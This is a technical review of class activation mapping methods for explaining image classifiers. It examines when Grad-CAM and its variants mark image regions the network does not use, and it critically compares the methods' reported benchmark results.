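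On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FA-CNN reached 81.78% accuracy with its fixed head, compared with 77.50% for the same network with a learned linear head. A ResNet-18 reached 77.74% with the same simple training procedure and 83.44% with a standard one.

The head has no negative weights, so no activation can directly lower a class's score. An activation can lower the class's share only by raising another class's score. The maps therefore show no negative evidence, which Farvardin and Chapman call a limitation. They suspect this is one reason methods that mask parts of the image did better in their test when only a few pixels were removed.

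## When Grad-CAM marks regions the model does not use

Grad-CAM can colour a part of the image that had no effect on the class score. It multiplies each activation map by a single weight, so a channel that matters at one position adds to the heat map wherever it is active.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, one above the other, and one channel responds to dog faces. The head uses only the top row of the grid:

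| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Derivative | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, with the average derivative of 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The score is 10, and all of it comes from the upper dog. Setting the lower dog's activation to zero wouldn't change the score, but Grad-CAM gives both dogs the same value.

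Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM because of this problem. They point out that each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map must have the same pattern as its activation map, inverted if the channel's weight is negative. But a head may use a channel heavily in one corner, not at all in another and with a negative weight in a third. Grad-CAM loses these differences because it averages each channel's derivatives over all positions.

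### The guarantee for a single linear layer

Draelos and Carin prove that when one linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM map at that convolutional layer highlights the positions that increase the class score. The score's derivatives with respect to the activations are the linear layer's weights, so the products HiResCAM sums at each position are the terms of the score, apart from the bias. Grad-CAM replaces all of a channel's weights with their average, so its map no longer matches how the network calculates the score.

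Only part of the guarantee carries over to deeper heads. With any head, if a position can't affect the score, its derivatives are zero and HiResCAM leaves it blank. But a position that affects the score can get the wrong sign. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(4 − 2a) and the activation a is 3. The score and its derivative are both 1, so the activation times the derivative is 3. This suggests that the activation supports the class, but setting it to zero raises the score to 4.

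Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method whose class-specific maps are guaranteed, for every architecture and layer, to mark only regions the model uses. For sensitive applications, they recommend CAM with a pooled head or HiResCAM with a single linear layer.

### Distances on PASCAL VOC and two chest scans

Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the model's calculation using PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They added a 512-channel convolutional layer to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, followed by one linear layer without pooling. For each of the 1,449 validation images, they computed the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between a method's map and the "ground truth", the locations the model had used.

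The average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet. For HiResCAM it was zero for every class and both networks, because the ground truth is by definition the HiResCAM map. The experiment therefore shows only that the two methods' maps differ in trained networks, and the argument for HiResCAM depends on the proof. It is also hard to say whether 3.03 is large without a comparison, such as the distance between the maps of two unrelated images.

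In one example, Draelos and Carin listed the 12 channels that contributed most to the Grad-CAM map and the 12 that contributed most to the HiResCAM map. The lists shared 10 channels. The maps mostly used the same channels but distributed them differently over the image, and Grad-CAM put more emphasis on channels that happened to cover more of the object. Grad-CAM's maps are often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's, which can help with outlining objects but doesn't make them more faithful.

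The error can also make a model look better than it is. For one photograph of a potted plant, the Grad-CAM map suggested that the network had relied only on the plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had contributed.

The medical examples come from AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. Draelos and Carin show two lung findings for which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a network that had used the right region. According to *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), AxialNet outperformed the networks it was compared with in both classification and localization, so these examples don't come from a poor classifier. But we can't tell from two selected scans how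 often this happens, and here too, the conclusion that Grad-CAM was wrong depends on HiResCAM being right.

### Four photographs with separate heads

A better test fixes in advance which parts of the image can affect the score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this with grids of four photographs in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification head, so the score for the top-left photograph couldn't depend on the other three. They then put another photograph of the same class as the top-left one in the bottom-right corner. A method that responds to the class wherever it appears will mark both corners.

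Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer marked both. Rao and colleagues attribute this to how Grad-CAM averages the gradients. In a ResNet, each head averages over its own quarter of the grid, so the derivatives are constant in that quarter and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages them over the whole grid, which gives a quarter of that constant, and applies the result at every position.

Gradient times activation was almost perfect on this test, with small errors that Rao and colleagues attribute to enlarging the map. It could hardly have failed, because the derivatives for the other three photographs are zero. Layer-CAM also keeps a separate weight for each position and avoided the problem. Grad-CAM's failure is therefore the informative result, and Rao and colleagues found it in both VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence.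 *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports the same result for VGG-11.

In another version of the test, where the four photographs each showed a different class and shared one head, Grad-CAM and gradient times activation did about equally well at the last layer. This is probably because the channels for one class are mostly inactive in photographs of the others, so spreading a weight over the whole grid does little harm. A test on images with one object per class can therefore miss the fault.

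### A network without access to the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the same fault with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem concerns a small network before training. It has one convolutional layer with K filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer, and the linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the grid. All other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If K is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position has a lower bound:

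E[M_ij] ≥ ((K − 20)/√K) · √(H′W′/(16π)) · (τ²/(HW)) · ‖m_ij‖

Here H × W is the size of the activation maps, H′ × W′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m_ij‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black. It is the same in both halves of the image, even though the lower half can't affect the score.

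The expected value is an average over random networks, and at any given position about half of them would produce a blank. Their channel weights are random and centred on zero, so the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a masked network on ImageNet, because training could remove the problem. They removed the last max-pooling from VGG-16, so that the first fully connected layer received the 14 × 14 grid directly, and kept that layer's weights at zero for the bottom nine rows of the grid. The top five rows cover 80 rows of pixels, and their receptive fields extend another 90 pixels down, so the network can use only the top 170 rows of pixels. The remaining 54 rows, 24% of the image, can't affect any score. The masked network classified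 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind:

- For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another.
- For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another, then cropped the pictures so that one of the two was mostly in the bottom strip.

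They measured how much of each map fell in that strip by dividing the L2 norm of the map's values there by the L2 norm of the whole map. The last row of the table is a calculated reference value.

| Method | STACK-MIX, share in the strip (%) | STACK-GEN, share in the strip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
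| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Same value at every pixel | 49.1 | 49.1 |

These shares are larger than they would be if they were calculated by adding up the map's values. A uniform map has 24% of its total in the strip but gets a share of √(54/224), or 49.1%. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is less than half of that, so its maps are weighted toward the part of the image that the network can use, but the strip is still clearly coloured.

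All the methods in the table except HiResCAM give each activation map a single weight. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM find this weight without gradients, by running the network again on altered inputs or activations, but their shares are only slightly lower than Grad-CAM's. Finding a better single weight therefore doesn't solve the problem.

HiResCAM's zero again follows from the construction, since the derivatives are zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid. But its maps have a different problem, also reported by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which is that they are blank over pixels that can affect the score. The maps are blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no effect on the score. The 82 rows in between can affect it through the receptive fields of cells higher up. HiResCAM correctly shows that the head doesn't use the lower cells,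 but someone who takes a blank cell to mean unused pixels will be wrong about more than a third of the image.

The experiment shows that the fault can persist after training in a reasonably accurate classifier. It is weaker evidence of how often the fault matters in practice, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues chose both the mask and the repeated animals to expose it. An ordinary VGG-16 has no such mask, although its weights differ between positions.

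### Which networks are affected

Many networks can't have this fault at the layer where people usually apply Grad-CAM. A pooled head weights each channel equally at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last layer. Bhavikatti and Stamp used only Grad-CAM for the rest of their malware study, and given their classifier's head, they lost nothing by leaving out HiResCAM.

A ResNet averages over the whole grid before its linear layer, so that layer has no separate weights for the lower half that one could set to zero. This weakens one of the arguments for the theorem's relevance, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' observation that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet.

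The reply holds only for the activations that are pooled directly. At an earlier layer, the head also includes convolutions and ReLUs, so the derivatives can again vary between positions. Suppose a channel has the activations [[5, 0], [1, 0]], and the next layer subtracts 2 from each and applies a ReLU, giving [[3, 0], [0, 0]]. Average pooling and a weight of 4 then give a score of 3. The derivatives at the first layer are [[1, 0], [0, 0]], with an average of 0.25, so the Grad-CAM map is [[1.25, 0], [0.25, 0]]. The bottom-left position gets a fifth of the maximum, although setting its activation to zero would not change the score.

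The fault can also occur at the last layer if the head has separate weights for each position, as in VGG-16, uses max-pooling, or produces a score for each part of the image. To check a particular network, one can compute G and see whether the derivatives within each channel are constant. If they aren't, one can compare the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps without another backward pass, because both use the same G.

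### The dummy axiom

A formal rule from game theory covers this fault. The Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its players, giving each the average amount they add when the players join in random order. Under one of its defining axioms, a player who never changes what any group earns, called a dummy, must get nothing. For a heat map, the players are the positions in the grid and the earnings are the class score.

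*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that Grad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom. Its example comes from image search, where the score is the similarity between two images. The function that compares the images deletes the left half of one activation tensor before averaging it. The Grad-CAM map still marks that half, because the positive weights from the right half apply there too. The two-channel example with separate weights has the same problem. Grad-CAM gave the highest value in the map, 3.5, to the bottom-left position, which was a dummy.

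Hamilton and colleagues describe the violation as typical whenever the derivatives vary between positions. But varying derivatives only make the violation possible. It also requires a nonzero weighted sum at a position the head doesn't use.

As a remedy, they apply integrated gradients to the activations. With a baseline of zero, the map is

M_ij = Σ_k A^k_ij · ∫₀¹ G^k_ij(tA) dt

where G(tA) is the gradient after multiplying all activations by t. Using only the gradient at t = 1 gives the HiResCAM map before any ReLU. The full integral corrects the sign error from the earlier example, where the score was ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(4 − 2a) and a was 3. The derivative is −2 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so it averages −1. Multiplying by 3 gives −3, which is exactly how much the score changes as a goes from 0 to 3. The price is a separate backward pass for every point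 on the path.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that replacing the score with its linear approximation at the given image makes each position's HiResCAM value equal to its Shapley value. For the original score, the two can differ. In the earlier example, where the score was the larger of two activations, 5 and 4, the products were 5 and 0. The Shapley values are 3 and 2, because the first activation adds 5 on its own but only 1 after the second, and the second adds 4 on its own but nothing after the first.

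### The case for averaging

Cai also says that averaging the gradients can help, because in deep networks they can be noisy or close to zero, while activation maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. Grad-CAM keeps more of that layout but may divide the score incorrectly among regions.

Some of Cai's measurements fit this view. He masked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the maps, so that mainly the highlighted parts remained visible, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. For VGG-16, the average drop was 25.07% with HiResCAM, compared with 22.44% with Grad-CAM++ and 20.42% with XGrad-CAM, which both use one weight per channel. However, HiResCAM's maps were smaller by Cai's measure, so they hid more of each photograph. A larger map can do better on this test by leaving more of the object visible, even if the network didn't use the extra area.

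Avoiding the fault doesn't necessarily produce maps that experts prefer. For *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a pathologist compared a cancer classifier's CAM and HiResCAM maps of 87 prostate tissue slides. He reported many more false positives with HiResCAM, which was more sensitive to patterns such as single chains of nuclei. Yet the HiResCAM maps agreed well with maps made by covering parts of the slide. A false positive here is healthy tissue that the map marks as suspicious. The classifier may still have relied on that tissue, so his judgement is better evidence of the maps' usefulness than of their faithfulness.

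### Conservation in segmentation networks

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it has a separate class score for each output pixel. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, ask whether heat maps for such networks are conservative, meaning that their values add up to the score they explain. For the output pixel in row r and column s, the condition is

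Σ_i Σ_j L_ij,rs = y^c_rs

where L_ij,rs is the contribution of position (i, j) to that pixel's score. Adding up these maps over a region of the output then gives a map for the region.

Seg-Grad-CAM, the usual extension of Grad-CAM to segmentation, adds up the class scores of the chosen output pixels and applies Grad-CAM to the total. Averaging the derivatives breaks conservation, as it does in classification. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues find that Score-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which don't use gradients for their weights, aren't conservative either. A conservative map also stops being conservative if a final ReLU removes its negative values.

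They illustrate the problem with a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, trained on road scenes from a camera that records 25 bands of light. For the class "road marks", the Seg-Grad-CAM map at an early layer showed contributions from nearly every pixel. When they instead multiplied each activation by its own derivative, the map looked much more sensible. Segmentation probably makes the fault easier to see, because an output pixel's score can depend strongly on nearby activations and hardly at all on distant ones, while Grad-CAM applies the same weights to both.

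Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues warn that the second map generally isn't conservative in a U-Net, even if it looks sensible. They give max-pooling and concatenation, which joins the outputs of two layers, as reasons, but neither is an obstacle by itself, because the earlier scaling proof covers max-pooling and also works for concatenation. Biases stop the products from adding up to the score, as do skip connections that carry information past the chosen layer. If a score is 2a + 3b and b bypasses the layer that contains a, the products at that layer add up to 2a, and the map omits 3b.

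Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues decided that none of these maps was reliable enough to compare networks trained on 1, 3 and 25 bands. Instead, they looked at the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of 32 activations at the same pixel plus a bias. Each activation's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly without a gradient, but it can't show which surrounding parts of the scene produced the activation.

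## Other ways to weight the activation maps

Many methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of activation maps but calculate the weights differently, each to correct a problem with averaged derivatives. The table applies several of them to the two-channel example, where the class score is 6 and the head does not use the bottom left.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Channel weights | Map before the final ReLU |
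|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | | 1 and −0.5 | [[2, −1.5], [3.5, 0]] |
| XGrad-CAM | The map's total doesn't match the score | 1.14 and −0.33 | [[2.29, −1], [4.24, 0.48]] |
| Grad-CAM++ | Several objects of one class | 0.13 and 0.14 | [[0.27, 0.43], [0.68, 0.42]] |
| LayerCAM | Derivatives that differ between positions | One per activation | [[8, 6], [0, 0]] |
| Ablation-CAM | Unreliable gradients | 1.33 and −0.33 | [[2.67, −1], [5, 0.67]] |

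Every map except LayerCAM's has its largest value at the bottom left. Changing a channel's weight can't correct this, because the same weight applies everywhere the channel is active.

### Totals that match the score

Grad-CAM's map in the example adds up to 4 instead of 6, because a plain average ignores whether the large derivatives belong to large activations. XGrad-CAM, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the activations to weight the average:

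α_k = Σ_ij A^k_ij · G^k_ij / Σ_ij A^k_ij

The weights in the example are 8/7 and −2/6. Multiplying an activation map by its weight and summing over positions cancels the denominator, leaving the channel's sum of products, 8 or −2. The combined map therefore sums to 8 − 2 = 6. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this property, conservation, as one of two axioms that XGrad-CAM is designed to satisfy. Their version of the formula also divides by the number of positions, which makes no difference after rescaling.

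The total matches the score only if the head has no biases. Even then, the final ReLU removes negative values, so the total can exceed the score. In the example, the total rises to 7.

XGrad-CAM can also put contributions in the wrong places even when their total is correct. All 8 points from the first channel come from the top left, but XGrad-CAM distributes them in proportion to the activations, giving 2.29 to the top left, 4.57 to the bottom left and 1.14 to the bottom right.

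XGrad-CAM needs one backward pass, like Grad-CAM. With a pooled head, the derivatives within a channel are all equal, so their weighted average equals their plain average and the two methods produce identical maps.

### Several objects of one class

Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small dog, and a different channel responds to each. On a 2 × 2 grid, the large dog's channel has an activation of 1 at three positions, and the small dog's channel has an activation of 1 at the fourth. The score's derivatives are 1 where a channel is active and 0 elsewhere, so every position contributes 1 point to the score. Grad-CAM's channel weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so its map shows the small dog's position as a third as important as each of the large dog's positions.

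Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replaced the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) gives the formula, in which Y is the output to explain and S_k is the sum of channel k's activations:

α_k = Σ_ij a^k_ij · ReLU(∂Y/∂A^k_ij)

a^k_ij = Y″ / (2Y″ + S_k · Y‴)

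Here Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives with respect to A^k_ij. If Y is the class score of a piecewise linear network, both are zero almost everywhere and the ratio is 0/0. Grad-CAM++ therefore uses the exponential of the score, Y = exp(y^c). As long as no ReLU switches, each differentiation of this exponential adds another factor of G^k_ij. The second derivative is exp(y^c) · (G^k_ij)², the third is exp(y^c) · (G^k_ij)³, and the ratio simplifies to

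a^k_ij = 1 / (2 + S_k · G^k_ij)

The software needs only the ordinary gradient, so one backward pass is enough. The exponential remains as a common factor in all the channel weights, but rescaling removes it, so the table above leaves it out.

How much Grad-CAM++ helps the small dog depends on the size of the derivatives:

| Derivative where a channel is active | Large dog's weight | Small dog's weight | Small dog's value relative to the large dog's |
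|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.0148 | 0.0050 | 34% |

If S_k · G^k_ij is much smaller than 2, the ratio is close to 1/2 everywhere. Grad-CAM++ then weights each channel by about half the sum of its positive derivatives, and the small dog gains almost nothing. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) compared the method with this simpler rule, which they call Grad-CAM+, and found the two "very approximately equivalent". They also criticise the ratio's derivation and numerical instability.

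A rough calculation for ResNet-50 supports them. With a pooled head, S_k · G^k_ij is channel k's contribution to the class score. If 2,048 channels shared a score of 20 equally, each would contribute about 0.01. Some channels contribute far more than others, but most probably contribute well below 2.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) warns that the ratio and the ReLUs in the formula can make the map change abruptly after a small change to the image or the network. But with the exponential, if the activations are not negative, the denominator is at least 2 for any positive derivative, so abrupt changes are more likely to come from ReLUs switching on or off in the head, which affects Grad-CAM too. Negative derivatives can make the denominator zero, for example when S_k is 6 and the derivative is −1/3. The formula discards negative derivatives, but software that calculates the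 ratio first has to guard against dividing by zero.

### Derivatives with opposite signs

Because Grad-CAM++ drops negative derivatives, derivatives of 4 and −4 in the same channel no longer cancel. But its channel weights also can't be negative, so a channel that lowers the class score still adds to the map. In the two-channel example, the bottom right lowers the score by 8, yet the map's value there is 62% of its maximum.

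Chattopadhay and colleagues tested this choice on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007. A version of Grad-CAM++ that kept the negative derivatives did worse than Grad-CAM, and they concluded that positive derivatives are critical for judging a channel's importance. But that version may also have done worse because the ratio can turn evidence against the class into evidence for it. For the −4 in the example's second channel, the ratio is −4/(2 − 6 · 4) = 0.18. The test therefore doesn't show that negative derivatives are harmful when a method treats them as negative.

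Whether Grad-CAM++ scores better than Grad-CAM depends on the test. Average Drop measures how far the network's confidence falls when it is given only the parts of an image that a map highlights, so lower values are better. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) multiplied each image by its map and, for a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC 2007, reported a drop of 5.72% with Grad-CAM++ and 10.97% with Grad-CAM. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) used the same data set and type of network but kept only the 15% of pixels with the highest map values. The drop was then 41.77% with Grad-CAM++ and 35.80% with Grad-CAM. A broader map leaves more of the image visible when the two are multiplied, but not when every map keeps 15% of the pixels, so part of Grad-CAM++'s apparent improvement may come from its broader maps.

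LayerCAM, by Jiang and colleagues (2021), also removes negative derivatives, but keeps the others at their own positions:

M_ij = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(G^k_ij) · A^k_ij)

In the two-channel example, LayerCAM gives the same map as HiResCAM after a ReLU. The two methods differ when the same position has both positive and negative products. If two channels contribute 5 and −4 there, HiResCAM gives 1 and LayerCAM gives 5. Because LayerCAM drops the negative products, its map can add up to much more than the score (14 instead of 6 in the two-channel example), and it can't show that one feature cancelled another.

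LayerCAM also combines maps from several layers, using a single backward pass. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) say in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that this makes the edges of objects more precise but can amplify activations unrelated to the class.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A derivative at the given image can be zero even when the feature matters. In the earlier example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which stops rising at x = 1, the derivative at x = 2 is zero, yet setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem, called saturation, can occur in a classifier when a feature is so strong that small changes to it no longer affect the head's output.

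Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies it by the difference between them:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For the function above, with a baseline of zero, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

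With several inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, the output changes at each point on the path at a rate found by multiplying each input's derivative by its difference x_i − x′_i and summing the products. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in output. The result also holds for networks with biases, because it concerns the difference between two outputs, not a single output.

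*IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) lists the two axioms behind the method. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, the sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero attribution for that feature. Sensitivity here doesn't mean the size of a derivative, and the plain gradient violates the axiom at x = 2. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. At an inner layer, this axiom applies to the head as a function of the activations. Two complete networks can compute the same function of the image and still have different activations there.

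### Integrating over activations or over images

Hamilton and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the activations of a convolutional layer to fix violations of the dummy axiom. They argue that the method works poorly on pixels because a well-trained classifier barely reacts to small pixel changes, which makes the gradients there uninformative. They also prove that Grad-CAM matches integrated gradients at the convolutional layer, computed with a single sample at the end of the path, only if each channel's derivatives are the same at every position.

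Saturation requires a non-linear head. With a pooled head, the derivatives of the class score are constant along the path, so integrating them from a baseline of zero gives the CAM map up to a constant factor.

The choice of baseline changes which features the map highlights. Suppose one position has an activation of 4 in a guitar channel and 3 in a player channel, both with a weight of 1. Compared with a baseline of zero, the channels contribute 4 and 3. Compared with a photograph of a guitar alone, with activations of 4 and 0, they contribute 0 and 3. Hamilton and colleagues show this effect in image search, where they explain why two photographs of guitarists are similar. Their explanation highlighted the guitar when they used no background image, and the player when they used a photograph of a guitar as the background.

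Integrated Grad-CAM uses a path between images instead. Sattarzadeh and colleagues start from a black image and gradually brighten it into the photograph. At each step t, they calculate Grad-CAM's channel weights and multiply them by the difference between the current activations and those of the black image:

M_ij = ∫₀¹ ReLU(Σ_k α_k(t) · (A^k_ij(t) − A^k_ij(0))) dt

A black image generally produces nonzero activations because of the network's biases, so using it as the baseline differs from using zero activations. The intermediate images are valid inputs to the network, while activations scaled by one half may not correspond to any image. But a darkened photograph may still be unlike anything in the training set.

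Integrated Grad-CAM's attributions don't sum exactly to the change in output from the baseline, as those of integrated gradients do. Integrated gradients multiplies each derivative by the whole distance from the baseline, whereas Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies it by the distance covered so far. For the saturating function at x = 2, Integrated Grad-CAM therefore gives 0.25, while integrated gradients gives 1. For x/2, which has the same output at that point but never saturates, Integrated Grad-CAM gives 0.5. The saturated feature thus gets half as much credit as an equally important one that isn't saturated. Each step also uses one weight per channel, so the map can still highlight positions that the head ignores.

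Sattarzadeh and colleagues compared their method with Grad-CAM on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The Average Drop fell from 49.47% to 47.96% for VGG-16 and from 35.80% to 34.49% for ResNet-50. The share of the map inside the object rose by half a percentage point or less. These gains are small, and the method's own proposers ran the test. Computing a map for ResNet-50 took 54.8 milliseconds with 20 steps, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

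### Weights without gradients

Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy proposed in 2020, measures what happens when a channel is missing. It sets the whole activation map A^k to zero, runs the head again to get the score y_k, and uses the relative drop as the weight:

α_k = (y^c − y_k) / y^c

In the two-channel example, removing the first channel lowers the score from 6 to −2, and removing the second raises it to 8. Ablation-CAM divides each drop in score by the original score, which gives weights of 8/6 and −2/6. XGrad-CAM has the same numerators because the head is linear, but it divides them by each channel's total activation. Dividing by the score makes Ablation-CAM's map add up to 7.33, and it also reverses the sign of every weight if the score is negative.

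This method works for a single saturated channel, because removing the channel changes the score, but it has trouble with redundant channels. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), and both activations are 1. Removing either channel leaves the score at 1, so both get a weight of zero, although removing both would lower the score to 0. Integrated gradients gives each of them 0.5.

Score-CAM, by Wang and colleagues (2020), leaves the activations alone and changes the image. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, rescales it to values from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. The network then classifies the masked image, and a softmax turns the results for all K channels into weights:

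β_k = f(image × mask_k) − f(baseline image)

α_k = exp(β_k) / Σ_l exp(β_l)

Subtracting the baseline's score does not change the weights, because the softmax cancels any constant that all the β_k share. If three masked images have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 whatever the baseline. If f is a probability instead, the β_k differ by at most 1, so the largest weight is at most 2.72 times the smallest. The map is then close to a plain average of the activation maps, even if some masks preserve the class and others hide it.

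Score-CAM's weights are always positive, so a channel that counts against the class still adds to the map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that this also makes the final ReLU redundant when the activations are not negative. A more basic problem is that Score-CAM tests the part of the image where a channel is active, not the channel itself. A channel that has no effect on the dog score can get a large weight if its mask happens to leave the dog visible.

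Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both need one run per channel, which means 512 runs for VGG-16's last convolutional layer and 2,048 for ResNet-50's last block. Ablation-CAM can reuse the activations and rerun only the head, but Score-CAM has to run the whole network each time. Dekdegue and colleagues measured an average of 4.036 seconds per ImageNet photograph for Score-CAM, about 144 times as long as Grad-CAM's 0.028 seconds. Group-CAM, which masks the image with groups of similar activation maps, took 0.498 seconds.

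The extra computation doesn't reliably produce better maps. Insertion and deletion scores measure how the network's confidence changes as pixels are added or removed in the order the map ranks them. Naidu and colleagues found that Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on both scores for VGG-16. For ResNet-50, Dekdegue and colleagues and Sahar and colleagues both found that it did better on insertion but worse on deletion. Sahar and colleagues also found that it did worse on both scores for DenseNet-121. All three groups were comparing Score-CAM with a method of their own.

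Naidu and colleagues' method, IS-CAM, combines Score-CAM with integration by averaging the scores for masks of increasing strength. On 2,000 ImageNet images, IS-CAM had an insertion score of 48.13% and Score-CAM had 48.22%, and their deletion scores were equal. The Average Drop improved from 66.03% to 63.30% for VGG-16 but got slightly worse for a ResNet.

### Proposals from 2026

Three proposals from 2026 report better results than earlier methods, and in each case the proposers made the comparisons themselves.

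ADAPT-CAM, by Sahar and colleagues, sets its parameters separately for each image:

1. It adds up the squared derivatives of each channel, so that opposite signs can't cancel. An extra backward pass estimates how quickly the derivatives change, and channels with rapid changes get less weight.
2. It multiplies this weight by the positive derivative at each position and by how much the activation there stands out from its neighbours. Adding up the results gives the channel's importance.
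3. It ranks the channels by importance and reduces their weights progressively from the top down.

Sahar and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring where in a channel the gradient is large. ADAPT-CAM uses these locations to choose the weights, but it still multiplies each whole activation map by a single number, so the final map can mark regions that don't affect the head's output.

On 500 ImageNet images, ADAPT-CAM reduced the Average Drop for ResNet-50 to 19.1%, from 41.2% for Grad-CAM++, the next best method. With ADAPT-CAM, the network became more confident on 25.80% of images when it saw only the highlighted parts, compared with 12.75% with Score-CAM. The insertion and deletion scores improved much less. ADAPT-CAM's insertion score was 0.530, compared with 0.523 for Score-CAM, and its deletion score was 0.084, compared with 0.088 for Eigen-CAM. The standard errors were 0.004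 to 0.013, so these two differences could be due to chance. Because the large gains were only in the two measures that mask the image, they might again reflect broader maps, although Sahar and colleagues describe their maps as compact. The deletion score improved far more clearly for two vision transformers, from 0.315 to 0.104 for one of them.

Fusion-CAM, by Dekdegue and colleagues, combines Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. It removes the lowest 10% of values from the Grad-CAM map and adds the Score-CAM map, weighting each by the network's score for the image masked with it. It then merges this sum, L1, with the Score-CAM map, L2, after weighting both in the same way:

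M = S · max(L1, L2) + (1 − S) · (L1 + L2)/2, where S = 1 − |L1 − L2|

If the two maps have values of 0.8 and 0.6 at a pixel, the combined value is 0.78. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.58. The combined value is never below the average of the two, so a region that one map marks wrongly will usually remain visible. Agreement between the maps isn't strong evidence that a region is marked correctly, since Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both use one weight per channel and can make the same mistake.

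For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Fusion-CAM had an Average Drop of 13.25%, compared with 26.32% for Grad-CAM and 20.13% for Score-CAM. Adding the two original maps was enough to lower it to 17.96%. Fusion-CAM's insertion score was 67.12%, up from 61.19% for Grad-CAM, but its deletion score was slightly worse, at 19.26% against 18.23%. Average Drop also favours Fusion-CAM because the method sets its weights by masking the image with a map and checking the score, which is nearly the same operation as the test. Fusion-CAM takes 4.219 seconds per map, slightly longer than Score-CAM.

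The two papers report conflicting results for XGrad-CAM. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Sahar and colleagues report an Average Drop of 64.9% for XGrad-CAM and 54.1% for Grad-CAM, while Dekdegue and colleagues report 22.5% and 26.3%. The two methods give identical maps when applied to the activations that ResNet-50 pools, so the reported differences between them must come from using another layer or from the software. The software may have taken the output of the last convolution before batch normalization and the ReLU, where the derivatives vary between positions. Such large differences between theoretically identical methods are a reason to doubt small gains in these tables.

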